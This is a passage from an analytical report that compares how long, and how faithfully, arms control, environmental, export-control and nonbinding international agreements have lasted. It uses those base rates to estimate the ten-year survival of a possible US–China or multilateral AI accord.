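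On these figures, the US–Russian limits were the shortest-lived agreements, but their members kept them better than governments keep summit promises. The second result depends on the grading standard. Partial compliance counts as a promise not kept in the 56% for summit promises, while only serious violations count against the nuclear treaties in their 75%. The Toronto researchers scored only 34 of 432 G7 and G20 cases as a failure or as action in the opposite direction. If partial compliance counts as keeping a promise, summit promises score 92% and the US–Russian limits rank last for both duration and compliance.

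Environmental treaties' first place in the compliance ranking is no more secure. All 36 Kyoto participants met their targets, but only 27 did so without credits or trading. Under the Paris Agreement, 13 of 195 members, or 7%, met the February 2025 deadline for climate plans. If that were the environmental figure, environmental treaties would rank last.

### Three definitions of an ending

The survival figures so far use different definitions of an ending. The environmental count includes three treaties that were replaced by successors, but the nonbinding count leaves out 36 informal groups that gained a treaty, a secretariat or both. The next table applies the same three definitions to every type of agreement. "Any ending" includes expiry, replacement and, for informal groups, becoming formal. "Withdrawal or collapse" excludes all three. "Ending or dormancy" adds agreements whose main functions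 have stopped, and counts their years only until then.

| Type | Any ending | Withdrawal or collapse | Ending or dormancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian nuclear limits | 56% | 82% | 55% |
| Multilateral weapons bans | 93–100% | 93–100% | 94% |
| Environmental treaties | 96% | 96–100% | 94% |
| Export-control groups | 94% | 83–100% | 88% |
| Nonbinding arrangements | At least 74% | At least 90% | At least 70% |

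The US–Russian limits and the nonbinding arrangements change most, by 27 and 20 points. Four of the six nuclear treaties ended through expiry or replacement, and informal groups were almost twice as likely to become formal as to cease operating. The weapons bans and environmental treaties barely change because few of them have ended in any way.

If we count only withdrawals and collapses, the gap between the US–Russian limits and the environmental treaties shrinks from 40 points to between 14 and 18. More than half of the original gap therefore comes from treaties that expired on schedule or were replaced by another treaty.

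The nonbinding figures are minimums because the total of 1,790 years covers only the 94 groups that were still informal in 2017. Vabulas and Snidal report that groups that became fully formal took more than 20 years on average. If the 55 groups that died or became formal each lasted 20 years, the total would be about 2,890 years, and the three figures would rise to 83%, 94% and 80%. They also treat a group that changes its name and membership as a single group. The G22, the G33 and the G20 share one record, for example, so some replacements are not counted as endings.

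Dormancy is the hardest of the three definitions to apply. The treaty banning nuclear weapons on the seabed last had a review conference in 1989, and the treaty on environmental warfare last had one in 1992. Both count as dormant from those dates in the 94% figure for weapons bans. But a ban can restrain its members without meetings, and nobody seems to want to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, so a forecaster could reasonably count neither treaty as dormant.

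New START shows the same problem in a more important treaty. The 55% figure treats it as dormant from February 2023, when Russia suspended it. The US State Department called the suspension "legally invalid", according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026). *Strategic arms agreements between the Soviet Union/Russia and the US*, a summary by the Russian state news agency TASS, notes that both sides kept to the numerical limits and continued to notify each other of missile launches, though a separate 1988 agreement also requires those notices. In September 2025 Russia offered to observe the limits for another year after the treaty expired. The United States did not reply, according to Liang's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (2026). Had it accepted, the limits would have continued as a nonbinding arrangement, but the treaty would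 still be counted as ending in February 2026.

Formal survival can also overstate what a treaty did while it was in force. SORT's limit on warheads was to apply on a single day, 31 December 2012, but New START replaced the treaty before then. SORT therefore contributed 7.7 agreement-years although its limit never took effect. Without SORT, there are five endings in about 96 agreement-years, a rate of 5.2% a year and ten-year survival of 59%.

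No one has checked these five sets of agreements for dormancy as thoroughly as Gray checked economic organizations. The figures for ending or dormancy are therefore probably too high, except for the six nuclear treaties, whose histories are well known.

### What six endings can show

The 56% for US–Russian limits rests on six endings, and chance alone could have produced a few more or a few fewer. If endings happen independently at a constant annual rate h, the number in 104 agreement-years follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events. With an expected number of endings m = 104h, the probability of seeing exactly k is

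P(k) = mᵏ exp(−m) / k!

A 95% interval leaves out the rates that would make six endings very surprising. The limits for m, the expected number of endings, are 2.2, where the chance of seeing six or more is only 2.5%, and 13.1, where the chance of seeing six or fewer is only 2.5%. Dividing both by 104 gives an interval of 2.1% to 12.6% a year, which corresponds to ten-year survival of 81% to 28%.

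The same method gives the other intervals.

| Type | Endings | Ten-year survival | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| US–Russian nuclear limits | 6 | 56% | 28–81% |
| Multilateral weapons bans | 0 | 93–100% | At least 93% |
| Environmental treaties | 3 | 96% | 88–99% |
| Export-control groups | 1 | 94% | 71% to over 99% |
| Nonbinding arrangements | 19 | 90% | 85–94% |

For the weapons bans, the interval is the one-sided bound from the rule of three.

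One more ending would have lowered the US–Russian figure from 56% to 51%, and one fewer would have raised it to 62%. A second closure would have cut the figure for export-control groups from 94% to 89%. A twentieth ending among nonbinding arrangements would have changed their figure by less than one percentage point.

These intervals account only for chance variation in the count, not for how the agreements were chosen, which matters most for the environmental treaties.

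### Gaps between types and gaps within them

If two types of agreement ended at the same rate, each type's share of the endings should roughly match its share of the agreement-years. The US–Russian limits and the environmental treaties together had nine endings in 784 agreement-years. The US–Russian limits account for 13% of those years, so at equal rates they should have had about one of the nine endings, but they had six. The chance of six or more at equal rates is about 0.03%, so the difference is almost certainly not luck. The same test gives a chance of about 0.2% when the US–Russian limits are compared with the nonbinding arrangements, and 1.6% when they are compared with the export-control groups.

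There is no such difference among the environmental treaties, the export-control groups and the nonbinding arrangements. If their underlying rates were equal, chance would produce an environmental record at least this much better than the nonbinding one about 11% of the time, and an export-control record at least this much worse than the environmental one more than half the time. The ranking of these three types may therefore be due to chance in a few cases.

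The evidence that the US–Russian limits are less durable than informal groups also weakens when expiry and replacement don't count as endings. The limits then have two withdrawals in 104 combined years, while 19 informal groups ended in 1,790 combined years. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three.

Small gaps can also come from how researchers count. Vabulas and Snidal cite a count in which 178 of 528 formal organizations had died, or 34%. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra 2023) draws on another widely used dataset, in which 200 of 534 had died, or 37%. The count of 561 organizations gives 39%. All three cover roughly the same organizations, so a difference of a few points between two types means little when the figures come from separate sources and methods.

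Ten-year survival varies far more within arms control than across the four types of agreement. Together, the six nuclear treaties, the seven modest US–Soviet accords and the eight weapons bans had six endings in about 830 agreement-years, or ten-year survival of 93%. That pooled figure falls between 94% for the export-control groups and 90% for the nonbinding arrangements, and with it the spread across the four types is six points. Within arms control, the same two governments concluded both the nuclear treaties, with ten-year survival of 56%, and the modest accords, with at least 91% if all seven are still in force.

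Survival differs even among the six nuclear treaties, depending on whether the text set an end date. The four with an end date had four endings in about 43 combined years, a rate of 9.4% a year, which gives ten-year survival of 39%. The two without one, the ABM and INF treaties, had two endings in about 61 combined years, which gives 72%. The 33-point gap is more than five times the spread across the pooled types, but a group of two treaties is too small to support a forecast by itself.

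Exits show the same instability. Schmidt, the only source here to apply one method to both security and environmental treaties, finds first exits from 3.7% of security treaties and 8.6% of environmental ones. The common table shows the reverse order, with exits from 0.8% of memberships in the weapons bans and 0.5% in the climate treaties. Schmidt's categories are also wider than the types compared here. They come from the UN's subject tags, which place the Outer Space Treaty under both security and environment, and they include treaties on narcotics and terrorism under security. About a third of the treaties fit none of Schmidt's four subjects.

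Compliance also varies more within a type of agreement than between types. For environmental treaties, it ranges from 7% to 100%, depending on the duty, while the spread between types is 44 points. Among summit promises, the United States alone scored 73% on one set and 27% on another over overlapping periods.

So a subject label such as "arms control" or "environmental" is a weak basis for choosing a reference class. The survival data firmly support only one difference, between limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals and almost everything else, and much of that difference comes from expiry dates the negotiators chose.

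### Why the compliance figures have no meaningful average

The four compliance figures in the common table average 82%, but that average has no clear meaning because the figures measure different things. Depending on the figure, a state complied if it avoided a serious violation over several decades, met one emissions target by the end of a fixed period, or fully carried out a promise within about a year.

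The average also changes with other choices a forecaster could just as reasonably make. If arms control is counted by treaty instead of by membership, the share with no serious violation is 50% for the US–Russian treaties and 0% for the three bans. Using the Paris deadline for environmental treaties gives 7%, and counting partial compliance with summit promises gives 92%. Together, these choices lower the average from 82% to 37% for the same government behavior.

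Weighting the figures by the number of cases does not help. The three weapons bans (the NPT, the BWC and the CWC) supply about 570 of the 1,050 cases and Kyoto only 36, so the result would mostly reflect the bans. It would also combine records with very different chances of detecting a breach, since outside researchers look for evidence on every summit promise they score, while nobody inspects BWC members.

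The two arms control records can be compared more fairly because both count serious violators. The US–Russian treaties had three violators in 208 member-years, or 1.4% a year. If memberships in the three bans have lasted 30 years on average, the bans had eight violators in about 17,000 member-years, or 0.05% a year, which is roughly thirty times lower. Part of that gap is real, but part arises because most members of the bans never had a weapons programme to hide, while both parties to the nuclear treaties had large arsenals and watched each other closely.

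## Why do the records differ so much?

The four records differ partly because of how people count and partly because of how governments behave. Ten-year survival is 40 points lower for the US–Russian nuclear limits than for the environmental treaties. About 12 of those points disappear if SORT and START I, which new treaties soon replaced, don't count as endings. Another 14 disappear if the SALT I Interim Agreement and New START, which expired on schedule without a prompt successor, don't count either. The last 14 come from the American withdrawals from the ABM and INF treaties.

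The first 12 points result from how endings are counted, since cooperation continued under a new text. The last 14 reflect a government's decision to leave. The middle 14 are harder to classify, because negotiators chose those end dates, possibly for reasons that also made the treaties fragile.

### What counting does to the figures

A treaty with an end date expires unless its members decide to extend it, while one without an end date continues by default. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) had an initial term of 25 years, after which its members had to extend it either for a fixed time or indefinitely. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely.

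The number of members also matters. In 2019 the United States gave notice that it was leaving both the INF Treaty and the Paris Agreement. The INF Treaty ended, but the Paris Agreement continued with its other members.

Counting exits instead of endings removes that effect, but the nuclear limits still look worse. They had two exits in 208 member-years, or about 1% a year, while the climate treaties had three in roughly 12,000, or 0.025%. However, both nuclear exits were American, and so were two of the three climate exits. The US exit rate was 1.9% a year for the nuclear limits and 4.8% for the climate treaties. Adding the other major environmental treaties it has joined, none of which it has left, lowers the second rate to about 0.5%. The remaining gap is less than fourfold, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in five. Much of the apparent difference between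 types of agreement therefore comes from which countries belong to them.

Most of the difference in compliance comes from the grading standard. Counting partial compliance as keeping a promise narrows the gap between Kyoto's participants and summit promises from 44 points to 8.

Self-reporting makes compliance with environmental treaties look better than it is. Governments can file false figures, as the Soviet whaling fleets did, or file none, which hides any breach of their limits. Chayes and Chayes (1993) point out in *On Compliance* that four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, only about half its members had fully reported their CFC use.

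Export-control breaches come to light mostly by accident. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq found that its nuclear weapons programme had used suppliers in the United States and West Germany, among others, where controls were presumably strongest. Without the war and the inspections, those sales might never have been recorded.

### Do states break rules by mistake?

Abram Chayes, a law professor, and Antonia Handler Chayes, a former US Air Force official, argue that governments usually mean to keep their treaties. Reassessing every rule takes time and money, so officials tend to follow existing ones. Governments also spend years shaping a treaty to suit their interests, and most accept that law creates a duty. Chayes and Chayes present this as a working assumption because they think nobody can measure overall compliance. They ask how a researcher would score Iraq, which invaded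 Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia.

On this view, known as the managerial account, most lapses have innocent causes. The treaty's wording may be ambiguous, a government may lack the money or skills to comply, or the required change may take time. The remedies are then better dispute procedures, technical and financial help, and more openness about members' actions. Sanctions are costly, hard to organise and seldom needed.

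The Montreal Protocol fits this account well. A group of experts found that most members that failed to report were developing countries that needed technical help. Russia ended CFC production almost five years after its deadline, with foreign money. Export-control groups fit the point about ambiguity, since their members have argued for years over which missiles and drones the guidelines cover.

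The managerial account explains serious violations of the weapons bans much less well. The six states that broke their NPT safeguards agreements had all failed to declare nuclear material or activities to inspectors, the Soviet Union hid its biological weapons programme, and Syria denied using chemical weapons. Governments do not usually conceal misunderstandings. But these cases are a biased sample, because a list of serious breaches leaves out the late reports and missed deadlines that the account explains best.

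Sometimes countries deliberately break a treaty after testing its ambiguities. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union built some as far as 400 kilometres from its border, which was arguably allowed, and the United States did not react. The Soviet Union then built the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres from the nearest border, and some observers thought the earlier silence had encouraged it. Chayes and Chayes accept that Krasnoyarsk was a violation, but note that Washington never seriously considered leaving the treaty over it. Washington got the radar removed through years of argument and by refusing to move ahead on other agreements.

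### Or do they mostly promise what is easy?

The main reply comes from Downs and colleagues. They accept that compliance is usually high and that governments rarely punish violations, but they reject the conclusion that punishment is therefore unimportant. They draw a comparison with a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsal time and still makes few mistakes because it has switched to easier pieces. Counting the mistakes without considering how hard the music was would suggest that rehearsals are useless.

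An agreement's depth is how far it requires members to depart from what they would have done anyway. Deeper commitments bring larger benefits, but they also make cheating more tempting, and the temptation grows faster than the benefits.

The invented figures below show the mechanism. Two states agree to cut their tariffs, and each gains a certain amount every year while both keep the agreement. A state that cheats gains extra in the year before the other side notices. The other side then abandons the deal for some years, and the cheater loses its yearly gain until the deal resumes. Each year's gain is worth 5% less than the same gain a year earlier.

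| Size of the cut | Yearly gain while both comply | Extra gain from one year of cheating | Years of punishment needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| Deep | 20 | 60 | 4 |
| Deepest | 25 | 500 | No number is enough |

For the shallow cut, losing one year's gain outweighs the 5 from cheating. For the deep cut, three lost years are worth about 54 today and four about 70, so it takes four to outweigh the 60 from cheating. For the deepest cut, even ending the agreement forever loses a state only 25 × 19 = 475, less than the 500 from cheating. A state would then cheat whatever the threat, so the two governments would have no reason to sign.

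Slower detection requires longer punishment. If cheating on the deep cut went unnoticed for three years, the punishment would have to last fourteen years instead of four.

Downs and colleagues use a fuller model in which both sides start with tariffs of 100%. Sustaining a 5% reduction requires the threat of two periods of punishment, and even the threat of permanent punishment can sustain a reduction of only about 37%. The numbers depend on the assumed benefits, but deeper cuts require more punishment wherever the temptation to cheat grows faster than the gains from cooperating.

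They then find few deep agreements that had little enforcement. SALT I froze land-based missile launchers at about their existing number and let submarine missiles increase. SALT II would have let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50–70%. In the Montreal Protocol's early years, most of the cuts in CFC emissions came before governments had ratified it. Fishing agreements were harder to keep, and members of eleven international fisheries commissions, including rich countries that could have afforded to monitor their fleets, often broke the rules.

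START I and the INF Treaty are the difficult cases, because START I cut missiles and bombers by about 30% and warheads by 40%, and the INF Treaty removed a whole class of missiles. Downs and colleagues accept that both treaties look deep, but suspect that a collapsing Soviet Union would have cut its forces anyway. They may be right, but their argument is hard to refute, since a critic can nearly always say that a state would have done the same without the treaty.

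The records partly support the depth argument. The two nuclear treaties that required least, the Interim Agreement and SORT, produced only minor disputes, while the more demanding INF Treaty ended over a serious violation. But START I also required a great deal and was well kept. The Paris Agreement does not fit the argument either. Submitting a climate plan on time is a very shallow duty, yet only 7% of members met the February 2025 deadline. Lack of capacity does not fully explain this, because the European Union and China also missed it. Governments faced no punishment for a late plan and gave other work priority.

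Evidence from environmental agreements also counts against the argument of Downs and colleagues. Simmons describes a database in which experts scored about thirty environmental regimes on how well members' conduct matched the rules. Compliance was generally high and tended to rise over time, even where the duties became stricter. The scores are judgements, and it is unclear what information the experts used. Still, stricter duties do not always bring more cheating, perhaps because technology makes them cheaper to meet, as substitutes for CFCs did.

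### Inspecting a rival can endanger it

Arms control inspections can create a security risk that pollution treaties mostly lack. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that states could relieve most fears of cheating by allowing inspections. But inspectors who can see enough to confirm compliance may also see things that would help in a war, such as how well a base is defended. An agreement therefore has to allow enough inspection to reassure one side without endangering the other.

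Their model has two states, one that might arm in secret and one that wants to stop it. The first will keep the deal if

[p + q(1 − p)] × R ≥ p × G − c.

Here p is the chance that a period of secret work produces the weapon, q is the chance that the other side detects work that has not yet succeeded, R is the most the deal can offer for compliance, G is the gain from having the weapon and c is the cost of the work. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, since the cheater loses R if it is caught, or if it succeeds and the weapon becomes known. The right side is the expected gain. The published version also discounts the next period slightly.

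Suppose p is 10%, R is 10, c is 0.5 and G is 40. The gain from cheating is 3.5, and the deal holds if the chance of detection is at least 28%. If the weapon is twice as valuable, the gain rises to 7.5 and the chance of detection must be at least 72%.

If satellites and spies can reach that level of detection, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise the first state has to open up, which it can safely do only up to a point. If openness becomes dangerous once the chance of detection passes 50%, only the first of the two deals is possible. Without that danger, some deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, because the two states could add inspectors until cheating was no longer worthwhile.

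Coe and Vaynman test this on three sets of negotiations.

- **Iraq, 1990–2003.** Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office responsible for concealing those programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein, and the CIA had placed people in earlier inspection teams while it was supporting plots against Saddam. Full access would have shown that Iraq had disarmed, and would also have shown his enemies how to reach him.
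- **The great powers between the world wars.** They limited battleships, which take years to build and are hard to hide, without inspectors. They could not agree on aircraft or land forces, which civilian factories and conscripts could expand quickly. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had in stock.
- **The Cold War.** An American proposal to freeze nuclear missiles failed in 1964, before satellite surveillance was good enough to check it, and SALT I succeeded after it had improved. Talks on intermediate-range missiles got nowhere while Washington demanded inspections anywhere at any time. They succeeded once negotiators had devised narrower checks, including a sensor at a missile factory that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others.

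The case histories are persuasive, but Coe and Vaynman chose which negotiations to study, and other things changed along with the danger of inspection. The Soviet Union accepted inspectors in the late 1980s while its leaders were seeking better relations with the West. The naval example is also weaker than it looks, because a navy could conceal a ship's true size even though the ship itself was hard to hide. Downs and colleagues cite research showing that Japan's cruiser *Atago* was 20% larger than announced, and that the United States failed to detect most Japanese violations.

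The theory mainly explains why arms agreements are rare and which ones governments manage to conclude. It explains less about how long they last, with New START the one recent exception. When Russia suspended that treaty in February 2023, President Vladimir Putin complained that the West wanted to inspect Russian air bases that Ukraine had attacked with what he said was NATO help. In Moscow's account, inspections that had seemed safe in 2011 had become a military risk.

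The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) tests this theory. Satellites cannot tell a weapons laboratory from a vaccine laboratory, so the theory predicts that governments would not have agreed to a ban without inspectors. They agreed to one anyway, and the Soviet Union broke it. The United States gave up little by signing, because it had already renounced its own biological weapons in 1969. Monitoring an environmental treaty, by contrast, rarely exposes military secrets. For example, an air-monitoring station in South Korea can detect illegal CFC production in China without revealing anything about Chinese defences.

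### Some problems are easier to solve

Ronald Mitchell, who started the main database of environmental agreements, has argued that researchers cannot compare treaties fairly without considering "problem structure", the features of a problem that make it easy or hard to solve. These include how much a state gains by cheating, whether others can see it, and whether a government can control the people whose conduct has to change. Negotiators also design treaties to fit the problem, demanding inspectors where they expect cheating. A treaty with strict rules and a poor record may therefore have dealt with a harder problem.

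Mitchell's study of oil tankers comes close to a controlled test because the problem stayed the same while the rule changed. Tankers used to wash oil into the sea with their ballast water. From 1954 an international agreement limited how much each ship could discharge, but they often discharged three to thirty times the limit. In 1978 governments required new tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which keep oil out of the ballast water. The tanks were expensive, yet nearly all owners installed them.

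Both schools use this case. Chayes and Chayes stress that port officials can easily check for a tank, while nobody could watch a ship's captain at sea. Downs and colleagues stress that a port could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its owner about $20,000 a day. The case shows that the form of a rule can turn widespread cheating into near-complete compliance. But the 1978 rule made violations easier to see and more expensive at once, so the case cannot show which change mattered more.

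Washington and Moscow concluded both the short-lived nuclear limits and the much more durable accords on hotlines and incidents at sea, so rivalry alone cannot explain the poor record of the limits. The limits also required more of both sides, needed closer monitoring and mattered more to the military balance.

**Changes in power and technology.** Arms limits reflect the balance of forces when governments sign them. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against missiles from smaller states, a threat its negotiators were not thinking about in 1972. It left the INF Treaty partly because China, which the treaty did not cover, had built many missiles of the banned range.

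Alliances give a larger sample. Simmons reports a study by Ashley Leeds and Burcu Savun which found that about 34% of alliance treaties over two centuries ended in opportunistic violation. Such violations were more than twice as likely after a member's power changed significantly, its political institutions changed or it formed a new outside alliance. Environmental treaties are less exposed to shifts in power, because a tonne of CFCs does the same damage whichever country has the stronger army. They are still exposed to domestic politics, as the two American withdrawals from the Paris Agreement show.

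### End dates and exit clauses are choices

Political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that governments sign some treaties for a limited term because they often cannot tell in advance how the benefits will be divided. A limited term lets them see how the agreement works out and then renegotiate. She illustrates the argument with the NPT's original 25-year term. In a later test on a random sample of agreements from the UN treaty registry, governments were more likely to set an end date when they were more uncertain about how the benefits would be divided.

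This explains why 14 of the 40 points in the survival gap are hard to classify. If negotiators set end dates because they were unsure of each other or of the technology, the dates partly reflect the fragility a forecaster wants to measure, and removing all expiries from the count would remove that information. But an expiry date can also give governments a chance to adapt an agreement. Of the four nuclear treaties with end dates, two led fairly directly to a successor, and the two governments extended New START once.

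Ease of exit explains less of the difference. Like other US–Soviet arms agreements, the ABM and INF treaties allowed a party to leave at short notice (six months for these two) if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. Most environmental treaties with a notice period require a similar one, of a year or less.

Other features of the text may matter more. Bang-Jensen's doctoral dissertation, *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, identified more than 4,800 withdrawals from treaties between 1919 and 2019. States were more likely to leave treaties with precise rules and treaties that gave authority to an outside body, and perhaps less likely to leave those with a procedure for settling disputes. Precision cannot be the whole explanation, because states left security treaties, some of which set precise limits on missiles, less often than economic, labour and environmental ones. Exits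 also clustered in periods of upheaval such as decolonisation and the end of the Cold War.

Flexibility can also help. Simmons describes research on the World Trade Organization (WTO) which found that countries with a legal way to raise tariffs temporarily were more likely to join and to make deeper tariff cuts. An agreement with no legal way out may attract fewer members or shallower promises. The export-control groups are the most flexible, with guidelines that give each government so much discretion that none needs to withdraw.

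### Does keeping a treaty change anything?

The managerial and enforcement accounts disagree about what a high compliance rate means, so studies of treaties' effects are a useful check. In *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman summarise a review their team published in 2022. The team searched 11 databases and 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties, according to an account on the Democracy Without Borders website. They combined the results of the 82 stronger studies.

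Treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects, except for those on trade and finance, which have consistently succeeded. Enforcement mechanisms were the only design feature that seemed likely to make other treaties more effective.

These findings favour Downs and colleagues. If members comply with most treaties while most treaties change little, many of the duties must be shallow. The history of trade agreements also fits their account. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the WTO's predecessor, either side in a dispute could block a ruling, and members authorised retaliation only once. As governments agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers, they gave the WTO faster procedures and made approval of retaliation almost automatic.

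But trade also differs from arms and pollution because a country that raises its tariffs soon faces higher tariffs in return, which its own exporters lobby to avoid. Even the effect of trade treaties is disputed. Simmons cites one study that found little difference in trade between members and non-members of the WTO and its predecessor, and another that found a clear increase once it counted territories and newly independent states that took part without formally joining.

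The review is also weaker evidence for some of the four types of agreement than for others. A statistical evaluation needs many countries, some inside the treaty and some outside. A two-party missile treaty does not allow that comparison, and neither does the Montreal Protocol now that every member of the United Nations has joined. An average across the 82 stronger studies is therefore little evidence about the nuclear limits, and it may leave out one of the most successful environmental treaties.

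### States sign what they expect to keep

Both schools agree that governments tend to accept commitments they expect to meet (selection). Chayes and Chayes see this as good news because a treaty that reflects its members' interests will need little enforcement. Downs and colleagues argue that, because of selection, the record of existing treaties reveals little about how well governments would keep more demanding ones.

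Selection shapes the records at several points. Governments drop proposals that they cannot monitor safely, which keeps the agreements most likely to fail out of the arms control record. States that expect to need a weapon stay out of a ban on it. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the landmine treaty, so its nearly perfect early record came from states that had less use for mines. Researchers add to the selection when they study famous treaties that survived.

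Simmons distinguishes between treaties that *screen* their members and treaties that *constrain* them. A difficult ratification screens, because only committed governments will go through with it. Penalties for breaking the treaty constrain, because they change what a government wants to do after joining. Nyarko finds that US treaties outlast executive agreements, which looks like a result of screening. The best evidence of constraint in Simmons's review concerns the International Criminal Court. From 2002 to 2006 the United States pressed the court's members to promise not to surrender Americans to it, and threatened some with the loss of military aid. Members with a strong commitment to the rule of law were more likely to refuse. Costa Rica, Estonia and Australia refused, mainly on the ground that they had already accepted a legal duty to the court, while Botswana gave way.

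Selection protects an agreement only while conditions stay as members expected when they joined. Finland and Poland joined the landmine treaty in 2012, when a Russian attack seemed unlikely, and both had left by February 2026. They had complied for over a decade, but that did not predict that they would leave when their security changed.

This is also why the evidence cannot show how much each cause contributed to the rest of the survival gap. The gap that remains after the counting effects consists of two US withdrawals from treaties that limited valuable weapons, involved a rival and dated from an earlier balance of power. Depth, the danger of inspection and changes in power would each have made withdrawal more likely in those cases. Separating these causes would require examples of deep arms limits between friendly states, or of shallow limits that needed intrusive inspections, and governments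 have had little reason to negotiate either.

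## What range do these records give for a hypothetical AI accord?

An AI accord that resembled the US–Russian nuclear limits would have about a 56% chance of still being formally in force after ten years. One that resembled any of the other groups of agreements would have a chance of about 90% or more. If the accord's form is unknown, reasonable guesses about it give a chance between 71% and 88%. These figures assume that governments have concluded an accord and that it has taken effect.

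### Four possible accords

Under **a US–China limit on training compute**, the two governments would cap the computing power that anyone in their countries may use to train an AI model. The closest record is that of the US–Russian nuclear limits, because here too two rivals would be restricting something of military value, and either could end the deal by leaving.

A broad treaty could ban certain AI systems, with many states promising never to build, for instance, one that can copy itself without human help. The closest records are those of the weapons bans. Most members would be giving up something they could not build anyway, as most members of the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties did.

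In **a suppliers' group for chips and model weights**, the few states that make advanced chips and leading models would agree on who may have them, much as members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group do for reactors. Chips suit this arrangement because they are physical goods made in a small number of factories. Model weights suit it less well because they are files that can be copied abroad without going through customs.

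In a **declaration**, governments sign a statement of principles. The United States and China have done something close to this twice. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, though Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* points out that this was not a formal agreement. In November 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

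| Accord | Nearest record | Five-year survival | Ten-year survival | Compliance in that record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–China compute limit | US–Russian nuclear limits | 75% | 56% | 75% of memberships without a serious violation |
| Broad ban | Multilateral weapons bans | 96–100% | 93–100% | 98.6% of memberships without a serious violation |
| Suppliers' group | Export-control groups | 97% | 94% | No figure |
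| Declaration | Nonbinding arrangements | 95% | 90% | 56% of summit promises fully kept, 92% at least partly |

The compliance figures use different standards, so they can't be used to rank the accords. For a compute limit, the six nuclear treaties, three of which had a serious violation, may be the more useful guide. For a ban, the 98.6% compliance figure is probably too high, because only a handful of states could break the ban.

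The 75% and 56% figures for a compute limit come from a formula that assumes treaties end at a constant rate. All six nuclear treaties lasted at least five years and four lasted at least ten, so the formula probably underestimates how many treaties survive the early years.

The most concrete AI agreement between Washington and Beijing fits none of the four forms well. In September 2026 they decided to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). They also agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which was to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The closest precedents are the Cold War hotline and the agreement on incidents at sea. If all seven of those modest accords are still in force, the record implies ten-year survival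 of at least 91%. That figure is not evidence about whether either side would restrain its AI developers.

### What the proposed treaties would change

The forecast for an AI accord depends partly on its terms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty of fifteen articles. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps that chips perform, and monitor those above 10²². The United States and China would form an executive council, each with a veto. Other states could join, and members would deny AI chips to states that did not.

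The draft treaty therefore combines a compute limit, a ban and a suppliers' group. The record of the nuclear limits is still the closest comparison, because the treaty could hardly function if the United States or China left.

This accord would also demand more than the early nuclear treaties did. SALT I froze missile launchers at about their existing number, but developers in both China and the United States had already trained models with four or five times the compute the proposed cap would allow. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the American gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. If Downs and colleagues are right that deep agreements are harder to keep, 56% could be too high for this one.

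The draft, however, has no end date. The two nuclear treaties without one, the ABM and INF treaties, ended at a rate that implies an 85% chance of lasting five years and a 72% chance of lasting ten. Two treaties are a small sample, but they match the draft's terms better than treaties that expired on schedule.

A member could leave on twelve months' notice if "extraordinary events" threatened its supreme interests. During that year it would have to give up its large chip clusters or permanently disable them. After it left, the remaining members could still act against any attempt to build superintelligence, using military force as a last resort. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these exit terms go beyond what they readily found in past treaties. Such terms should deter withdrawal, but they might also deter governments from joining, or lead a dissatisfied member to cheat instead of leaving.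 Base rates cannot settle which effect would be larger.

Finke proposes almost the opposite, a compute cap agreed by China and the NATO states that would end after five years. In that time a new organisation would work out the conditions under which members could safely raise the cap. If members could not agree on them, they could extend the accord by two years or let it end. None of the treaties in Finke's survey sets criteria for ending the whole treaty; they mostly say how a single state may leave.

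Under Finke's terms, the same accord would not be in force after ten years unless the forecaster counts the second phase as a continuation, so it is more useful to estimate whether it would reach its fifth year. Counting only the two withdrawals from the nuclear treaties gives a rate of 1.9% a year and a 91% chance of getting that far. However, Finke points out that with an end date, developers who expect no renewal can use the last years to prepare a rapid expansion, and lobbyists know exactly when to press governments.

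Finke also suggests a four-month notice period, shorter than in most of the 86 agreements in an earlier study (the 28th percentile). The period is meant for a case in which a state outside the accord suddenly acquires enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would need to be free to respond within that time. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months because they worry more about a departing member than about an outsider, and want time to verify that the departing member cannot race ahead.

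Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, partly because the Washington Naval Treaty was relatively successful. The treaty is weak support for this, since Japan ended it by giving notice.

### When nobody knows the form

A forecaster who does not know which accord governments will conclude can combine the four. Let wᵢ be the chance that an accord, if there is one, takes form i, and let Sᵢ(t) be the chance that an accord of that form survives t years. The weights add up to 100%, and

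S(t) = Σ wᵢSᵢ(t).

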